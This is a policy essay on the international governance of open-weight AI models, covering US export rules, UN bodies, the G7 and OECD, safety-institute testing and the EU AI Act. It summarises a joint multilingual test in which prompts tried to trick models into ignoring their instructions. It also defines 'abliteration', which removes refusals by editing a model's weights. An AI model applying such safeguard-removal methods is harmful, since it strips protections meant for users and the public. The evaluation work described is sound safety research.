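The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models. It argued that they help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they could become global standards, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get compute. It didn't offer to pay for a leading open model.

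The policy's weakness is that supporting open weights in general also helps Chinese developers, who make the best open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, is almost twice as far behind the leading closed models as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Officials have argued for more than a year about how to respond.

### DeepSeek and the Entity List

One option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. In 2025, a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's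 military and intelligence operations.

Listing DeepSeek would restrict what Americans can send to the company, but using a downloaded copy of its models would remain legal, because someone who downloads the weights sends DeepSeek nothing of value. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it says that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips and software, and it would probably deter cautious businesses from using its models.

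### The July 2026 debate

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. ChinaTechNews, which draws on reporting by Axios, lists several measures that officials had considered over the previous year:

- putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List;
- having the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office warn businesses about Chinese models;
- making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromises them;
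- using supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about harm to innovation had stopped these plans. By July several of them had left, and advocates of tighter security had gained influence. These advocates wanted to discourage Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, the threat of listings and publicity about security weaknesses. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

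The liability proposal would probably have the largest effect of the four. Many businesses use Chinese open-weight models through American hosts, and a host that had to guarantee a model it didn't train might well drop it. Large companies that can run the weights themselves would barely be affected.

Sacks opposed restrictions and said that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources said that every few months, large AI companies or their allies brought officials proposals to restrict open models. Commercial motives are easy to believe, since a free model of nearly the same quality limits what companies can charge for a closed one. But the security concerns could still be valid, and Sacks himself had defended the restrictions on Anthropic a month earlier.

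On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups answered with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI. By 3 August, Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories, including Google. OpenAI's signature complicates Sacks's account because OpenAI is one of the leading closed laboratories.

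The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI more widely, increase competition and let users control their own data. They concede "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The shutdown of Fable 5 six weeks earlier was a good example of this risk, but it does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

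Many of the signatories would also profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims about safety, but less of a reason to doubt that customers want open models, since the companies profit from these models only if customers want them.

The letter's signatories also want to keep distillation legal. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House had accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. The signatories agree that some distillation is unlawful but want narrow legal remedies, because developers routinely use one model's outputs to improve another. A broad ban would hurt American open-model developers as well as Chinese ones.

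None of the measures discussed in July seems to have become a general rule by early December. There appears to be no government-wide ban on buying Chinese open-weight models, only limits set by some parts of government. In early 2025, for example, the US Navy and the state of Texas told staff not to use DeepSeek for official work or on official devices.

### American policy in December 2026

| Activity | US rule in early December 2026 |
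|---|---|
| Selling the most advanced AI chips to China | Banned |
| Selling Nvidia H200s and equivalent chips to China | Licence, decided case by case |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer has American headquarters |
| Supplying chips to a data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese companies | Licence, wherever the data centre is |
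| Offering foreigners hosted access to an American model | No general licence; Commerce claims the power to require one by letter |
| Sending the weights of a closed model abroad | No specific control since 19 November |
| Publishing a model's weights | No licence |
| Downloading and using a Chinese open-weight model in the United States | Legal |

The United States now has looser rules than China on publishing weights. China's licensing rules are still a draft, but the duty to register with the Ministry of Commerce before releasing the most powerful models has applied since 16 October. American companies need no permission to publish weights. However, the Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access to large models, whereas the US government cut off such access in June.

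Most American policy rests on executive decisions that can change quickly. The comment period on the November rule runs until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate passes it and the president signs it, BIS will have a much firmer basis for controlling remote access to chips, and perhaps to models on its control list.

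## The United Nations: openness and capacity as public goods

The United Nations has brought most of the world's governments into its discussions on AI, and its members have formally recognised open models as useful for development. But the UN can't make a developer publish weights, and it has asked for far more money than anyone has publicly promised.

### Open models in the Global Digital Compact

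Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN declaration. The compact, which is not a treaty, counts open AI models among "digital public goods", along with open-source software, open data, open standards and open content. Governments commit in it to developing and sharing these goods.

The Compact requires digital public goods to respect privacy and other applicable law and to "do no harm", and the models that governments promise to develop should be "safe and secure". Economists don't include such conditions in their definition of a public good. A published model that helps a bank repair its software and a thief break into it is a public good in the economic sense, but it may not be one in the UN's. The Compact doesn't name anyone to decide such cases, so China can cite it in favour of open releases, and another government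 can cite it to justify holding back a dangerous model.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the two bodies that the Compact had called for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and civil society a place to discuss it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both.

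The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, none can be UN staff, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and China have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

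The Panel publishes one report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe what happens when a company publishes a model's weights but can't tell governments whether to allow it. It must also keep to non-military matters, which leaves a serious gap because one of the main worries about open weights is that a hostile army or intelligence service could use them.

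The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly gave it seven subjects, the last of which is the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules.

The Assembly passed the founding resolution without a vote, but when it appointed the Panel in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Ukraine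 supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

The Panel can't regulate anything, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead than as an objection to the Panel's actual powers. Guterres has since called for considerably more than reports and discussion.

### What the Panel wrote about open models

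The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. The report compares models by how much control outsiders have over them and how well developers can limit misuse. Outsiders have no control over proprietary models, a medium amount over open-weight models, and somewhat more over open-source ones. The Panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" once they have published the weights, and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models.

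The Panel says open-weight models offer a "sovereignty advantage" over data and access, for reasons AISI also gives. It cites crop-yield prediction and medical imaging tools that developers in poorer countries have built on them. Its main concern, like AISI's, is that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). The Panel considers closing this safety gap important as open models reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. It also reports that researchers consistently want developers to test models before publishing them, and it sees a role for the UN in coordinating safety standards.

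This is a fair summary of the trade-off, but some of the evidence for it is weak. One of the two sources the Panel cites for malicious use of open models is Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign in 2025. The attackers used Claude, a hosted model, and Anthropic detected them and banned their accounts. The case is good evidence that a hosted model can be misused and that its owner can respond, but little evidence of how often criminals use downloaded ones. The Panel also discusses open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek under the heading of open-source AI, although its own comparison separates the two.

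The Panel's evidence on language is more useful to a government choosing a model. Tigrinya has between seven and nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". To correct such errors, somebody has to collect good Tigrinya text, fine-tune the model on it and have doctors check the results. Open weights would let an Ethiopian university do that work without asking the developer, but it would still need staff, data and compute. The Panel suggests cheaper access to hosted models and free computing credits as other ways to support local developers.

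### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

Open models were on the agenda but didn't become one of the main points of agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging:

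- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries benefit;
- human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, especially those of children;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The item on the list closest to open weights is a call for access to "relevant technologies and resources". Either hosted access or a downloaded model would satisfy it.

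Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries outside the two AI superpowers as facing a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. At a side event hosted by the Red Cross and a Geneva security institute, researchers presented a comparison of AI risk policies in eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU and India. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the German political foundation FES, reports that the researchers found common ground on testing before deployment, incident reporting and the protection of frontier models' weights. Protecting weights normally means preventing their theft, which is pointless for a model that anyone can download. To turn this common ground into rules, governments would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

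### Capacity building: a resolution, a network and a fund

China sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI capacity building, which passed by consensus in July 2024 with American support. The resolution encourages countries to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and technology, but does not require it. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That wording fits China's complaints about American chip controls, and WAICO's agreement has a similar phrase. China and Zambia lead a group of countries at the UN that promotes capacity building, and in February 2026 China urged the Scientific Panel to make the subject a "core issue".

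Two practical proposals followed. The first is a network of centres that would train people and share expertise. Guterres (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026. Such a network is cheap because it relies on existing institutions, but for the same reason it can't supply much that they don't already have.

The second is a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in 2024. In the Compact, governments asked for a study of voluntary ways to pay for capacity building. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises the resulting report, which Guterres submitted in July 2025. The aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The options include small contributions from technology platforms, development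 bonds and joint financing with development banks.

In late 2025 developing countries asked for a task force on financing. The United States, the EU and the UK opposed creating a new institution. The EU and the UK seem to have objected to a new body with a claim on their money rather than to UN work on AI in general, since both supported the Scientific Panel a few months later. The opposition was a serious setback for the fund, because rich governments are among the few donors that could fill it.

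Guterres said at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the fund's target was $3 billion, or "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). In July he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund. No pledge to it appears to be public.

| Purpose | What the UN asked for | What it had received |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | No publicly known pledges by early December 2026 |
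| Network of capacity-building centres | Nominations from governments | Centres in more than 20 countries by July 2026 |
| Support for the Panel | Voluntary contributions on top of existing UN resources | Money or help in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

Three billion dollars would be twelve times the planned Pax Silica Fund, but it would buy only about 75 megawatts of AI data centre capacity at $40 billion per gigawatt. Shared equally among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, it would come to about $23 million each, enough for a few hundred advanced chips. A country couldn't train a leading model on those chips, but it could run several copies of Kimi K3 for its ministries, universities and hospitals. A fund of this size would therefore achieve much more if good open-weight models remained available.

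Sharing hardware would make the money go further. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Regional pools would suit small island states, which would struggle to staff a large cluster of their own or use it fully.

### Guterres on open source

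Guterres has praised China's open models more warmly than any UN text has. At the WAICO signing on 16 July 2026, he called open source an important way to spread the benefits of AI and said that others could learn from China's work on open models, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). The next day he told the Shanghai conference that "the open source strategy of China is an enormous global success". He asked for open models that countries can adapt, affordable computing power, and training for users.

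Some of this was courtesy to his hosts, and it doesn't commit the UN's members to anything. WAICO has promised to support the UN's work but is outside the UN system. Still, the substance of his remarks is reasonable. A country needs all three things he listed, and Chinese companies had done more than those of any other country to supply the first.

In the same speech, Guterres asked for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. He didn't explain how these would apply to open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

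### The call for a framework within a year

That question became more pressing on 23 November 2026, when Guterres called on governments at the end of the Barbados AI safety summit to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

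He went further at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as calling for common baselines for frontier systems and for accountability that extends to the companies that build them. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold manufacturers to account.

The reports of these speeches don't mention open weights, but any tests of open-weight models would have to come before release, while the developer can still fix a flaw. Chinese officials could require such a test at registration, under the country's new system. The United States has no equivalent and would have to rely on its voluntary evaluation scheme or create something new.

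The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will then hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. On this timetable, a short political text by November 2027 looks possible, but a treaty with independent inspectors does not. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

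### Universal membership and its price

The best argument for the UN is that every country already belongs to it. All 193 members can take part in the Dialogue, while WAICO began with 29 signatories and had 38 by November, and Pax Silica had 25 at the latest firm count. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, do not take part in major discussions of AI governance. If that count and the attendance figure both refer to UN members, at least 88 of those countries sent delegations to Geneva. A small state can speak there without first choosing between China and the United States. It can also use the Panel's assessment of open models, which was not written by companies from either country.

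Attendance doesn't prove influence, though, and critics can point to how slowly the UN moves. The advisory body published its proposals in September 2024, and the Panel's first report came out 22 months later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, within three weeks of the Geneva meeting, so the report doesn't cover it. Supporters can reply that most of the delay was political. Once the Panel existed, it produced a report in about four months, and it can issue a brief on open weights at any time. This is a good defence of the UN's scientific work, but not of the fund, which was still only a proposal two years after the advisory body recommended it.

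Although money is short, UN support could attract other donors and help them make better use of what they already spend. That may work for training, where the network of centres has made a start. Chips and electricity cost much more, and governments that want them soon will probably have more success with a development bank or a bilateral deal.

The hardest problem is the United States' distance from the UN process. According to the Panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. A framework without the United States would leave out most of the leading closed models. Spain's representative answered the American objection in February by arguing that AI creates an interdependence which no state can govern alone. This is true of published models, which are available in every country from the day of release,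 but that is no reason for the United States to accept UN rules if it thinks it can manage the risk through its own laws and alliances.

Other governments could still make a UN framework matter by writing its tests into their own purchasing rules. An American company that wanted to sell to forty health ministries would then have a reason to comply, whatever its government thought of the UN. Ministries could also apply the tests to open-weight models before installing them, though this wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading the files.

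## The OECD, the G7, the summits and the safety institutes: openness case by case

The OECD, the G7, the AI summits and the national safety institutes neither promote nor oppose open-weight models in general. Their member governments accept that openness has benefits, but many also want somebody to assess what a powerful model can do before its developer publishes the weights. Most of this assessment is voluntary, and the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models have mostly not taken part.

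### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD has 38 members, most of them rich democracies. It adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles encourage governments to invest in open-source tools and open datasets, but contain no rule on publishing a model's weights.

Canada and France started the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to support joint research. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and the combined body had 44 members, six of them from outside the OECD. Three of those six (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) have since become founding members of WAICO.

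The OECD influences policy on open models mainly through research and shared definitions. In May 2026, G7 ministers cited the finding in its paper *The Benefits of AI Openness* that open-weight models can raise economic output.

### The G7: a code and a vocabulary

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, reporting incidents and securing model weights against theft. The code has no separate rules for open-weight models. A developer that plans to publish its weights can follow the advice on testing but not on securing them.

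Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code, in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply it and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, took part in the first round, but no Chinese developer did. The scheme makes companies' practices easier to compare, though it relies on their own accounts.

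The G7 (2026) addressed open models directly on 29 May, when its digital ministers published a non-binding *Vision on AI Openness*. They credit open models with good value for money, adaptation to local needs and "strategic digital autonomy". They add that "openness should be assessed in light of" several problems, including possible military uses, security flaws and weak points in supply chains. Most of the text is about terminology. The ministers ask people to stop using "open" without explaining what they mean, and propose four labels.

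| G7 label | What the developer releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data that it can't share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Restricts some uses |

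Under the G7's definitions, Kimi K3 belongs in the lowest category, "Weights Available AI", because its licence puts conditions on large commercial users. Most people call it an open-weight model, but a ministry that used the G7's labels and asked for "Open Weights AI" in a tender would exclude it.

The labels rank models by openness, not danger. A small translation model and a powerful hacking model could both be "Open Weights AI". The ministers leave the risks to future work and, oddly, describe them as risks of AI that "is not fully open". Fully open models may be easier for outsiders to inspect, but people can remove their safeguards just as easily.

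### The network of safety institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work well, since the members mostly try to agree on how to test models. They don't appear to have taken a common position on open weights.

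*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each member's role in the network's three published joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024, led by the United States, the UK and Singapore. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

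Open-weight models suit joint testing because each institute can run an identical copy without asking the developer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that members ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on two testing platforms to compare their methods.

### Testing two open-weight models in ten languages

The multilingual part of the second exercise is the best documented. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. They wanted to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can mark the answers.

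1. The institutes collected 699 prompts from public test sets. Of these, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. They translated the prompts from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu and Japanese, using machine translation and native speakers. Some languages got only part of the set.
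3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models, and a third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People at the institutes judged the answers in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the language model, the human judgement counted.

On average, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The safeguards were weakest against the trick prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models answered only about half of these acceptably.

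The automated judge was useful but unreliable. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

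These figures are only indicative, because the institutes mostly used a single run and had few reviewers for each language. They also published the scores under the names "Model A" and "Model B", so a ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 can't tell which did worse. The institutes tested the models with safeguards in place, so the results give a Kenyan clinic some idea of how its own copy would behave in Kiswahili but are a poor guide to what a criminal could do after removing the safeguards.

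Both models had been available to download since mid-2024, so the exercise couldn't have affected the decision to release them. The same was true of Llama 3.1 in the pilot. The network's methods could help a government judge a release, but its published exercises on open-weight models took place after those models were released.

### Who runs the tests

Joint testing also shares capacity, though the network shares some parts of the work more than others. Kenya, its only African member, reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and built new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in either exercise, while the institutes that led the tests also ran them. Australia ran tests in both exercises, and some other members did in the third. These included the EU's AI Office, which was one of three to run the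 cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They don't attribute the division to wealth alone, since Canada doesn't seem to have run a model either, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from the records whether either country chose its role.

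Direct access to an open-weight model can be cheap. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one Nvidia H100. An institute in Nairobi could rent an H100 for a few days and repeat the Kiswahili test itself. Testing a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, and the institute couldn't run the test on a closed model in the same way unless the developer gave it access.

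### The summits in Paris and Delhi

The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 as meetings about safety and have since moved towards access and economic growth. The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, as released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), described its approach as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and the UK refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

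Both endorsed the declaration of the India AI Impact Summit a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as supporters, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes China and Russia, so the declaration is one of the few texts on AI that all the main powers have accepted.

The wording on openness is weaker than in Paris. It says that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help people copy and adapt AI systems. An application is a finished product built on a model, so a government could support this sentence while opposing the release of powerful weights. Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had proposed that signatories commit to open-weight models, but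 the final text contains no such commitment.

The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework to promote "access to foundational AI resources", support local innovation and make countries' AI industries more resilient. The participants only "take note of" the charter, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without adopting it. They also take note of a platform for sharing successful uses of AI.

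Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, object that none of this includes a concrete commitment to open-source AI. They contrast it with recent trade agreements, such as the one between the United States and Indonesia, which oblige governments to protect trade secrets and let data flow freely. The contrast shows that governments can make binding promises about digital technology when they want to. The declaration may still have some diplomatic use, since a text with firm duties on open models would probably have lost the support of either the United States or China.

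### Current AI

The Paris summit also produced Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest. Governments, foundations and companies, including France and Google, launched it with $400 million in commitments and hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. The initial $400 million is more than the planned Pax Silica Fund but less than a seventh of what the UN wants for its Global Fund for AI.

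Current AI shares capacity by paying for things that many countries can use, such as datasets, open tools and independent audits. Suppose it paid a team to record and transcribe medical conversations in Kiswahili, with the patients' consent, and then publish the data. Hospitals in Kenya and Tanzania could both use the data to adapt an open-weight model, and neither government would have to join a bloc or buy from a particular company.

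Large companies could use the same data for free to improve the products they sell. Chandrasekhar and Ávila make this objection to open resources in general. They want some of the value to go back to the communities that create these resources, for example through licences that require reusers to contribute. Such conditions would be fairer to the people who made the data, but would make the data less open.

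### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, is more specific about open weights. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft from the United States;
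- Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia from Europe;
- Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan;
- the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The call stayed open to new supporters. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but leaves out Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

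In the clause on open weights, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". Abliteration means finding the part of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse requests and editing the weights to suppress it. It takes much less computing power than training a model.

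The clause is a compromise between companies with different businesses. Anthropic keeps its weights private, while Hugging Face depends on other companies publishing theirs. The developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks but only "acknowledge" the risk from removed safeguards, without promising any particular action. They also promise ways to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

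The call's most useful promise may be to publish test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The call mentions the safety institutes' network as a body that could make results easier to compare. If the results name the models, a ministry could consult the results before choosing a model, which the anonymous scores from the 2025 exercise didn't allow.

The French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no deadlines and no shared limit on acceptable risk, and developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

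### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a much larger group of countries to agree on AI. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20 group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, as his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

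The G20 includes the United States and China, so a G20 compact could cover the home countries of nearly all leading developers of open and closed models. But two governments that stayed out of the Paris Call would have to agree to it.

Burnham's main principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Negotiators would have to decide how this applies to a downloaded model. A hospital that runs a copy can switch it off, but nobody can switch off every copy at once. Open weights therefore satisfy the principle quite well if "control" means control by the user, but cannot satisfy it if "control" means that a developer or government can stop a dangerous model everywhere.

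### The EU's binding rules

Unlike these voluntary forms of cooperation, the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and public weights, unless it poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

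Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions. Its licence restricts some commercial uses, so it is unlikely to count as free and open source. By the usual rule of thumb, K3 would also pass the compute threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained an earlier, much smaller model on more than twice as many. Moonshot would therefore have the full set of duties in Europe. The EU belongs to Pax Silica, but its rules on models don't depend on whether a developer comes from a Pax Silica country.

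The table compares what these texts ask of a developer that is about to publish a model's weights.

| Text | Supporters | Binding? | What the developer should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | OECD members and some other countries | No | Manage risks; nothing specific to weights |
| Hiroshima code | G7 | No | Test the model and reduce its risks |
| Vision on AI Openness | G7 | No | Describe accurately what it is releasing |
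| New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No | Nothing specific |
| Paris Call | 6 governments and 10 companies at first | No | Disclose known risks; support outside tests "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Yes | Above the risk threshold, test the model and reduce serious risks |

### The case for judging each release

Models differ too much for one rule to suit them all. A university in Nairobi might adapt a small model to recognise crop diseases, while a large company might train one that can find unknown flaws in banking software. A ban on open weights would stop the university's work for no good reason, but a right to publish anything would protect the release of the company's model. Governments can only tell such models apart by testing them.

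The assessment should focus on marginal risk, the harm a release would make possible beyond what people can already do with other models, ordinary software and the internet. The first downloadable model that can write a certain kind of malicious code adds a lot of danger, but another adds little once several can do it. Evaluators would therefore test a model with its safeguards removed, compare it with those already available, and estimate how long defenders would need to prepare.

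They would also have more choices than yes or no. A developer could offer hosted access first and release the weights after defenders had fixed the flaws the model could find. Or it could remove dangerous training data, as Moonshot did with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This flexibility is the best argument for the approach, because a short delay may prevent much of the harm and inconvenience users very little.

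This approach requires someone to make the decision, and in practice the developer does. Apart from the EU's compute threshold, which triggers duties rather than a ban, none of these texts sets a level of danger or specifies who should apply it. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June showed that a company and a government can disagree about how serious the same weakness is. Anthropic could take the model offline while they argued, but with an open-weight model they would have to settle the matter before release.

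### Developers outside the group

An obvious objection to voluntary testing is that it can't bind companies that haven't volunteered. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai haven't signed the Paris Call, and China isn't in the safety institutes' network. Even if every signatory tested its models carefully, an outsider could publish a dangerous model that people everywhere could download. The signatories would have paid for tests, and perhaps delayed their own releases, without preventing the harm.

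Supporters of testing reply, fairly convincingly, that evaluators can test an open-weight model without an outsider's cooperation once it is public. The UK's AISI has already measured the hacking skills of such models. Tests of closed models also give some warning, because open models reach the same hacking skills some months later. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can tell banks and hospitals roughly when to expect it in an open one, which gives them time to repair their systems.

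Governments can also use their own laws to pressure outsiders. The EU can fine a Chinese developer that puts a risky model on the European market without the required tests, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply.

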